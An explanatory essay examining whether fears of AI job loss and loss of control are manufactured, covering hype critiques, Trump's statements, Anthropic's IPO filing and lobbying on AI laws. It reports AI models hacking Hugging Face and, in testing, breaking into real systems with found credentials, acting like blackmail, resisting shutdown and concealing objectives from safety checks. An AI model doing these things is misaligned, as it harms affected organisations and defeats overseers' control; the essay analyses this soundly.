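# Is public fear of AI job loss and loss of control manufactured or reasonable?

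## The two fears and the claim that they are manufactured

People have two main fears about artificial intelligence (AI). One is mass unemployment, in which AI does so much of today's paid work that millions of people cannot find jobs. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Specialists had argued about both for years. In 2026 the argument spread to television news, street protests and the American midterm elections, and several prominent people, including the president of the United States, responded that somebody was manufacturing the fear.

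People who say the fears are manufactured disagree about who is responsible. Some blame the AI companies, others wealthy donors who want to stop the technology, and others politicians. The charge also mixes several questions that need different evidence, such as whether a person who raises an alarm profits from it and whether the alarm is correct.

### Jobs and control

The fear of job loss can be checked against data. Governments publish employment figures every month, so economists can look for displacement, meaning the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does work that people did. They still disagree about causes, since interest rates and trade also affect the figures. A forecast of mass unemployment in ten years is as hard to test today as any other ten-year forecast, but economists can compare it with new data each year.

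No comparable figures exist for loss of control, because most of the feared events have not happened. People who expect them rely largely on an argument that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out in steps. It is hard to tell a machine exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his wish for gold turned his food to metal. Staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goal unchanged will help a system achieve whatever goal it ends up with, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. An AI able to improve itself might then pass human ability quickly and reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. If people noticed that it was pursuing the wrong goal and tried to stop it, it would have a reason to resist and the ability to succeed.

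In the worst version of the fear about loss of control, humanity dies out. Swoboda and colleagues use the term "existential risk" only for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation. Misuse is a separate risk, because a person who uses AI to design a deadly pathogen has not lost control of the AI.

Some of the feared events have happened. In July 2026 AI models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Amodei is extrapolating from a real attack to a takeover, and readers who cannot check the extrapolation have to decide how far to trust him. The accusation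 that fear is manufactured therefore matters more for the fear of losing control than for the fear of losing jobs.

### Propaganda, hype and honest warning

The word "manufactured" covers two complaints, about how a message spreads and about whether it exaggerates. Propaganda here means organised communication intended to shift opinion for the sender's ends, whether or not it is true. Hype is praise or alarm about a technology that is stated more strongly than the speaker's evidence supports. An honest warning is one the speaker believes and states no more strongly than the evidence allows.

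An organised, paid campaign can spread a true message. Since 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has bought advertising in which former smokers describe their cancers and amputations, and smoking does cause these harms. People can also sincerely believe something false. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops in the fields.

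A sincere but frightened researcher can overstate a case as easily as a salesman can, and so can a hostile critic. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and treats its supposed power as the danger.

### Who accuses whom

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) makes the fullest academic case that these fears are manufactured, and it accuses the industry itself. It starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society, and officials bring in measures that often outlast the scare. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI reverses this pattern, because the people raising the alarm are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the frontier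 developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On their account, when these people say their product could destroy civilisation, they are also implying that it is powerful and therefore valuable.

They define their central term, "moral panic", as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. Anyone who calls fear of AI a moral panic therefore assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute.

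David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, makes nearly the opposite accusation, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors and the groups they fund. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports both his accusation and responses to it. Most of the donors belong to Effective Altruism, a movement that encourages people to use data and reason to do the most good. Some of its members rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes a more partisan version from September 2026, in which Trump accused the Democrats of stoking panic, and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested there was a coordinated "psyop".

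| Version of the charge | Accused | Alleged motive | Accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are selling their product | Leaders and investors of frontier developers | To make AI look powerful and raise its market value | Luccioni and LaCroix |
| Companies want favourable rules | The same people | To strengthen their own authority over regulation and draw attention from present harms | Luccioni and LaCroix |
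| Donors are funding alarm | Dustin Moskovitz and other Effective Altruist donors | To turn the public against AI and win strict rules | David Sacks, in Roytburg |
| Politicians and media are exploiting alarm | Democrats | To sabotage the country and Trump's legacy (Trump); to gain in an election season (Sacks and co-hosts) | Donald Trump and David Sacks, in Basu |

Critics of the media more often fault reporters for being credulous than for their motives. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects that reporters covered the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, but hardly asked where such claims come from.

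These versions partly conflict. Luccioni and LaCroix think alarm enriches AI companies. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Both sides can be right only if they mean different speakers or different effects. ABC News reports that stocks slipped at the prospect of a slower AI build-out on the Monday after Amodei called for slower development. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that alarm reliably raises stock prices.

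"Favourable rules" could mean either few rules or heavy ones. In a 2023 editorial that Swoboda and colleagues summarise, the journal *Nature* complained that doomsday talk weakens calls for regulation, which would help a company lobbying for few rules. Other critics suspect regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms. A company seeking capture would lobby for heavy rules, such as licences that small rivals cannot afford.

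Ball thinks the industry imposed the story of doom on everyone else by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. He thinks the industry now seems to believe the myth itself, a possibility the table leaves out. If so, a chief executive who gains from a warning isn't necessarily lying.

### Trump's changing statements

Trump, the most powerful person to call these fears manufactured, has shifted his position. On Sunday 13 September 2026 he played down the need to check AI development but acknowledged that some regulation was necessary, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day, in a series of posts on his own network, Truth Social, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He said that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centres,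 and that the only guardrail the technology needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also compared the fear to warnings about climate change. He was answering Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all asked for more government oversight.

Two weeks later Trump hosted executives of AI companies at the White House. He stressed self-regulation over government rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), and said afterwards that the companies had signed a voluntary accord. The same day, 29 September, he signed an executive order that replaces the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term refers to all AI, not to superintelligence in the technical sense.

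On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump tasked the force with keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests, and said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

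Trump told CBS in November, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters (2026), in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, found it unclear how much he would accept. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements" that needed careful management, and he rejected regulation that would stifle it. Accounts of his wording differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust". Opposing robust regulation would rule out much more, because a president could oppose globalist regulation and still pass strict laws at home.

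So Trump moved from mocking the alarm to saying there were dangers and that he could manage them, but he stopped short of binding rules. The two positions contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because in the September posts he denied that AI would take over and destroy humanity, and "bad elements" could mean something as ordinary as fraud.

### Four questions, and what a motive proves

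A person who calls the fear manufactured may be answering any of four questions:

1. Does the speaker gain from the message? Company accounts, lobbying disclosures and donors' records bear on this.
2. Does the speaker believe it? Private statements help here, and so does what the speaker gives up by saying it.
3. Did the message cause the fear? Polls over time and experiments on audiences can help to tell.
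4. Is the claim true? For that one has to look at employment data and at how AI systems behave.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Sacks concludes that "propaganda money" has reshaped the American debate, citing polling in which 83% of respondents in China, against 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides the spending of Effective Altruists, so the gap does not show that the money changed opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, a campaign about extinction is a poor explanation for the fear of unemployment.

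Critics say that talk of existential risk drove up hype and investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this. They offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed raised concern about existential risk.

Concluding that a claim is false because the speaker gains from it is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A man who sells smoke alarms stands to profit when he tells you that your kitchen is on fire, but that doesn't make him wrong. Adelstein makes the same point about the donors, writing that some wealthy people thinking the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

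Motive does matter when the listener has only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose a listener gives some danger a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, hearing a warning changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. A disinterested expert would give the warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing that warning raises the odds eightfold, which brings the probability to about 47%. A speaker who profits from alarm might give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. That warning raises the odds only by half, which brings the probability to about 14%. If a speaker would give the warning regardless,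 the probability stays at 10%. The warning should lower the listener's estimate only if they have reason to think that the speaker warns more readily when the danger is absent, and a profit motive alone is not such a reason.

Readers need to discount evidence less when outsiders can check it, though an interested party may still choose which results to publish. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, but readers can still check the paper's premises one at a time.

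The same discount applies to reassurance from people with a financial stake in AI. Jensen Huang, who has called the risks of AI overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies buy, and Sacks has a venture capital firm. Trump's question about industry leaders who call for their own ruin was a jibe at their business sense. It could also be a reason to take them more seriously, but only if the warnings do cost their companies money, because people seldom say things that will cost them money unless they believe them.

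## Whether extinction warnings help AI companies sell and raise money

Critics on the left think extinction warnings help AI companies sell products and raise money, even though telling customers that a product might kill them looks like bad business. They reason that a machine that could wipe out humanity would have to be enormously powerful, and that investors and customers pay for power. In their view, an executive who talks about extinction makes the company look more valuable, whether or not he means to.

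The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives an economic reason why extinction warnings help sell AI. The technology costs vast sums, its business model is still speculative, and investors will get their money back only if people let it into most of their working and private lives. Companies therefore need to sell something extraordinary, and Serazio asks what could be more powerful than a technology capable of causing extinction. He jokes that anything that can end civilisation can surely handle some work emails. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, writes that stories of "rogue" AI agents win press coverage and impress potential investors. He thinks the companies themselves are the greater threat because of the harm they do to the environment.

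Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" means criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". It began as a complaint about critics rather than companies. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow says Mark Zuckerberg sells investors a "mind-control ray", an exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns the public about the ray repeats Zuckerberg's claim for free.

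Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applies the term to the AI companies. He also answers the objection that people who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would stop building AI. He says these people believe the risk justifies the work, because if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. Warnings can therefore help a company raise money in a second way, by persuading investors that it is the safest one to build AI, even if the technology's power doesn't impress them.

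Warning that a product is dangerous doesn't always help a company sell it or raise money. Makers of nuclear reactors don't advertise the size of a possible meltdown, because fear of one brings protests, inspections and delay. A warning about AI can work as an advertisement when the same skill makes the AI both dangerous and useful. For example, a program that can break into a bank's network can also find the security holes the bank needs to close. Extinction warnings work less well as advertising, because extinction would kill the customers and shareholders too.

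If companies warn of extinction to raise money, their warnings should be strongest in front of investors, intensify before a fundraising round, and go beyond what outsiders can confirm. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) centers its theory on the last of these. It argues that "deep hype" keeps attracting attention and investment for longer than ordinary hype, which disappoints people within a few years, because its promises are set in a future too distant and vague for anyone to check now.

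### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. US companies file this document, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They write it for prospective investors, so it is a good place to check whether a company makes its extinction warnings stronger for that audience.

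*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But length alone is a poor measure of alarm. The risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is 50,400 words long, and few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction.

The wording is more unusual. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" unless its makers develop and run it with proper safeguards. Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

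Some of the disclosures describe events that have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems while being tested for hacking ability. In one case, a model found a password and used it to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

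Anthropic was just as frank about its ability to monitor its models. They write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic expects this could make their behaviour harder to measure. A catastrophe might also be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

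Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" in the same document. He complains that existential risk appears briefly and only in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats getting AI to do what people intend as a fairly ordinary problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

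They are comparing the filing with different things. It is extreme compared with other prospectuses but mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and his colleague Evan Hubinger said in September that the chance of extinction within ten years was above 10%. The sentence in the filing gives no number and reports the concerns of unnamed people. The State of AI, an industry website, had predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, liability and damage to reputation. They did much of that but kept the word "existential".

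So Anthropic described AI's dangers more mildly to investors than its leaders do to the public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch. When it wanted to impress investors, it wrote about benefits, saying that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. Anthropic could claim that AI would be enormously powerful without mentioning extinction.

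Seymour's second route has better support. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that Anthropic presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders said they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Anthropic's pitch to investors therefore included the danger of AI as a reason for the company to exist.

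The law explains much of the rest. US rules require a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement leaves out an important fact, and they need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. Courts have also often dismissed suits over optimistic forecasts when the company had included specific warnings with them. Disclosing a risk therefore helps protect a company from lawsuits. Because Anthropic's chief executive had already spoken publicly about human extinction, its lawyers would have had good reason to mention it, whatever the sales team wanted or the founders believed.

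The accounts of actual incidents deserve more weight than predictions made in interviews. Anthropic could face lawsuits for describing a break-in that did not happen or for hiding important details of a real one, but not for making a prediction.

Anthropic also listed its own warnings as a business risk in its IPO filing, telling investors that its position on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out that opponents might use the company's public statements about risk against it in court. Months earlier, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) had noted that some investors could value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit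 corporation, which has a legal duty to weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. None of this shows that the warnings lose money overall. A risk section lists what might go wrong, so it would not be expected to mention that the warnings also attract customers.

OpenAI's filing would make a useful comparison, but it is not public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially in June and had not decided the timing of any share sale. Investors in general cannot yet read how OpenAI describes the same dangers when it is legally answerable for what it says.

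### Whether warnings come before money, and bring it in

Some of the dates fit the theory. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus. The next day it expanded a programme that gives outside organisations access to its most capable hacking model. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic warned at the same time that many other companies might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. The wave of alarm in September, which began with Jacob Coxon's resignation on the 8th, came ten weeks before Anthropic sold its shares.

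Coxon is an unlikely promoter of AI companies, though, because he was leaving both Anthropic and the industry, and he accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as marketing.

Extinction warnings didn't scare investors away from Anthropic's IPO. The company had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Existing shareholders were selling only about 24 million of those shares, according to Anthropic (2026), so nearly all the money went to the company.

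Anthropic had ordinary financial attractions for investors, whether or not its extinction warnings also helped it raise money. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the previous one, and by Mowshowitz's reading of the accounts it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Investors who had doubts also gave ordinary financial reasons. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the price was too high given the uncertainty about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could hold off competitors. The investor Ken Fisher advised waiting, because a better time to buy often comes long after a company goes public.

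OpenAI has had less success raising money. On 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "given everything happening with safety" this was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). That month OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December the company had cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had expected, and had raised about $11 billion.

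Altman talked about danger while OpenAI was looking for money, as the theory predicts, but the money came in slowly. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the difference between the two companies, which is that OpenAI's operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Those losses are also a reason to be cautious about Altman's account of the delay, because concern about safety is a more flattering reason to stay private than weak demand. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of their warnings from that of their finances, but nothing in OpenAI's year suggests that warning of danger is a reliable way to raise money.

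The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because frontier developers are almost always raising money. Anthropic's draft filing came soon after a $65 billion private round that valued the company at about $965 billion, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO*. Almost any warning in 2026 would have come shortly before or after a fundraising. A fair test would compare how often executives give warnings in months with and without a fundraising.

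*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, has the same problem. It traces how Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The essay notes that each change came at a higher valuation. When Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones in October 2024, the rating group SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Warning of catastrophe while softening a promise to pause invites suspicion, but Anthropic's valuation was rising steeply throughout, so a change made for any reason would probably have come at a higher one.

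Serazio looks at a longer period. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. But ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter, and Swoboda and colleagues think its success explains both the investment and the worry.

### Models too dangerous to release

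Companies have sometimes claimed that a particular model was too dangerous to release to the public. Outsiders can test that claim, unlike a forecast of extinction, which nobody can check in advance.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. The company published a small version but held back the full one because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one, which was more tentative than the headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. In August two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of similar size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said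 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The commercial timing looks suspicious in hindsight. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, a month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The warning also overstated what GPT-2 would do, although much better models later made machine-written spam common. GPT-2 is the critics' best case because a warning about a mostly hypothetical danger got immediate attention.

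Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a harder case for the critics. Anthropic said it would not offer the model to the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*. The warning came close to a sales pitch, because each of those organisations was also a possible customer and Anthropic was telling them that they urgently needed something only it could supply.

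The danger was less hypothetical this time. In July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus were into other organisations' real systems. These incidents show that AI models can hack real targets, but they don't show that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell openly.

Anthropic's June forecast about its rivals also included a date, which Belsunces Gonçalves says deep hype avoids. By June 2027, anyone can check whether other companies have models that hack as well as Mythos and whether those models were released with weaker safeguards.

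Real incidents therefore support the companies' warnings about hacking, which were probably also excellent advertising. No one has confirmed that an AI able to break into a network could also end humanity, and no test of hacking can settle the question. Seymour argues in Jacobin that this leap depends on a confusion. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that talk of extinction treats those goals as a real cause when they are only a figure of speech.

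### A fear older than the companies

The people who first worried about machines escaping human control had no AI to sell. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns the Earth into them. He expanded the argument into his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

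Marketing therefore cannot explain where the idea came from, and it doesn't explain why people inside the companies seem to believe it. The reporter Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023, when it was still a small company. In a passage the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable new restaurant whose kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning. Seymour has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe today's kind of AI could become superintelligent on its own, but he thinks its builders see themselves as something like prophets, summoning a digital god that will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right on both points, the warnings are mistaken but sincere.

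The idea that AI could cause human extinction is old, but companies can still use it commercially, and it was useful early. Good opens his essay by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, so he linked AI's promise with its danger from the start. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Musk, one of OpenAI's first backers, used to say that climate change was bad but would not kill everyone, whereas AI could make humanity extinct. Amodei later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which says it exists partly to avoid AI's dangers and has now raised $81 billion from the public.

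## Whether AI companies warn of danger to get rules that favour them

An AI company could also profit from public alarm through regulation. If frightened legislators pass rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small one can't, the large company spends a little money and faces much less competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. In 2026, David Sacks accused Dario Amodei of attempting this, after Amodei asked Congress to regulate companies like Anthropic.

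### How a safety rule can keep rivals out

Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork. A company with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 20% of its revenue on compliance, which might ruin it. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02%, and might consider that worth paying if the law drove even one serious competitor out of business.

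Requiring a government licence before a company can train or sell a model also favours large companies, because a start-up has less money to live on while it waits. And large companies can spare staff to advise the licensing agency on what to require.

Many AI bills apply only to models whose training took more arithmetic operations than a set limit, called a compute threshold. A high enough threshold exempts small companies, but a fixed one will cover more of them each year as computing gets cheaper.

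Open-weight developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developers can't recall these copies or see what people do with them. They may therefore find it impossible to meet a duty to monitor users or switch off a dangerous model, while a company that runs its models on its own servers would find the same duty only a nuisance.

Legislators can remove much of the incumbents' advantage by exempting smaller companies. If the $10 million law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the small company in the example pays nothing, and no company pays more than 2% of its revenue. Anyone who suspects capture should therefore check early who is exempt.

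### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how sincere and self-interested groups can back the same rule. His example was the laws in parts of the United States that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors that day. The Baptists supplied a respectable public argument for the laws, so the bootleggers did not need to make one.

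Yandle found the same alliance behind environmental law. In 1977 Congress in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal from the western states. This pleased both environmentalists and the eastern producers of dirtier coal.

A group's support for Sunday closing isn't enough to tell whether its members are Baptists or bootleggers. The two differ over details such as policing. A Baptist would also want the police to raid bootleggers, while a bootlegger would want the police to be inattentive.

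An AI company can sincerely worry about danger and also benefit from the rules it proposes. Ben Thompson, who writes about business strategy and rejects the doomsday predictions, believes that concern about safety does motivate Amodei's call for a slower pace. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) adds that slower progress would also relieve frontier developers of several business problems caused by rapid improvement. If Thompson is right, Amodei's sincerity doesn't show whether his proposals favour Anthropic.

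The details of the rules a company supports are more useful evidence of its motives. A company seeking rules that favour it would want duties that apply to its small rivals, preferably duties it already performs, and would try to weaken any power the government could use against it. A company that mainly feared the technology would want a regulator able to stop the company's own models, and would accept exemptions for small firms wherever they posed little danger.

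### What the companies supported and opposed

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. OpenAI also wrote that month that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Critics suspected Altman of trying to protect OpenAI's lead, but a company trying to crush start-ups would have left out the exemption for less capable models.

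OpenAI was less keen on the rules legislators were writing. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, although he had proposed something close to that two years earlier.

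AI companies had to take a position on California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. It covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of those models. If complying had cost $10 million, it would have added less than 10% to the cost of training such a model.

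OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it on behalf of start-ups, although few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model. Its better argument was that many start-ups build on open-weight models, which a company such as Meta might stop publishing if it could be liable for what others did with them.

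Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

The companies then fought over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with no federal safety law to replace the state rules. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove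 it.

California and New York later passed milder laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but it already published a safety plan, so the law changed little for it. It was less supportive of an early version of RAISE, and its co-founder Jack Clark warned that the fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that the bill did not apply to those companies.

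| Measure | Who was exempt | In favour | Against, or seeking to soften it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models costing $100 million or less to train | Elon Musk; Anthropic, with reservations, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules (2025, defeated) | It would have freed AI companies of every size from most state AI rules | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, through lobbyists | Anthropic |
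| SB 53, California (2025, law) | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less, from the main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted compliance with federal or European schemes to count instead; technology trade groups |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025, law) | As in SB 53, in the final version | OpenAI and Anthropic, in the final version | Andreessen Horowitz |

The big developers fought SB 1047, the heaviest rules on offer, which they probably would not have done if they had been using fear to obtain heavy rules. A defender of the capture theory could answer that the bill was no use to them because it exempted small firms. But OpenAI, Google and Meta did not ask for a version without the exemption. They asked for fewer state rules, which helps large and small developers alike. So if these companies were seeking favourable rules, they mostly wanted light ones, which warnings of extinction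 are unlikely to produce.

The theory that AI companies warn of danger to get heavy rules fits Anthropic better, because it supported more regulation. But the laws it endorsed spared small companies and would have put most of their burden on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

### The calls for a slower pace

In 2026 the companies' leaders began asking for much more than published safety plans. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

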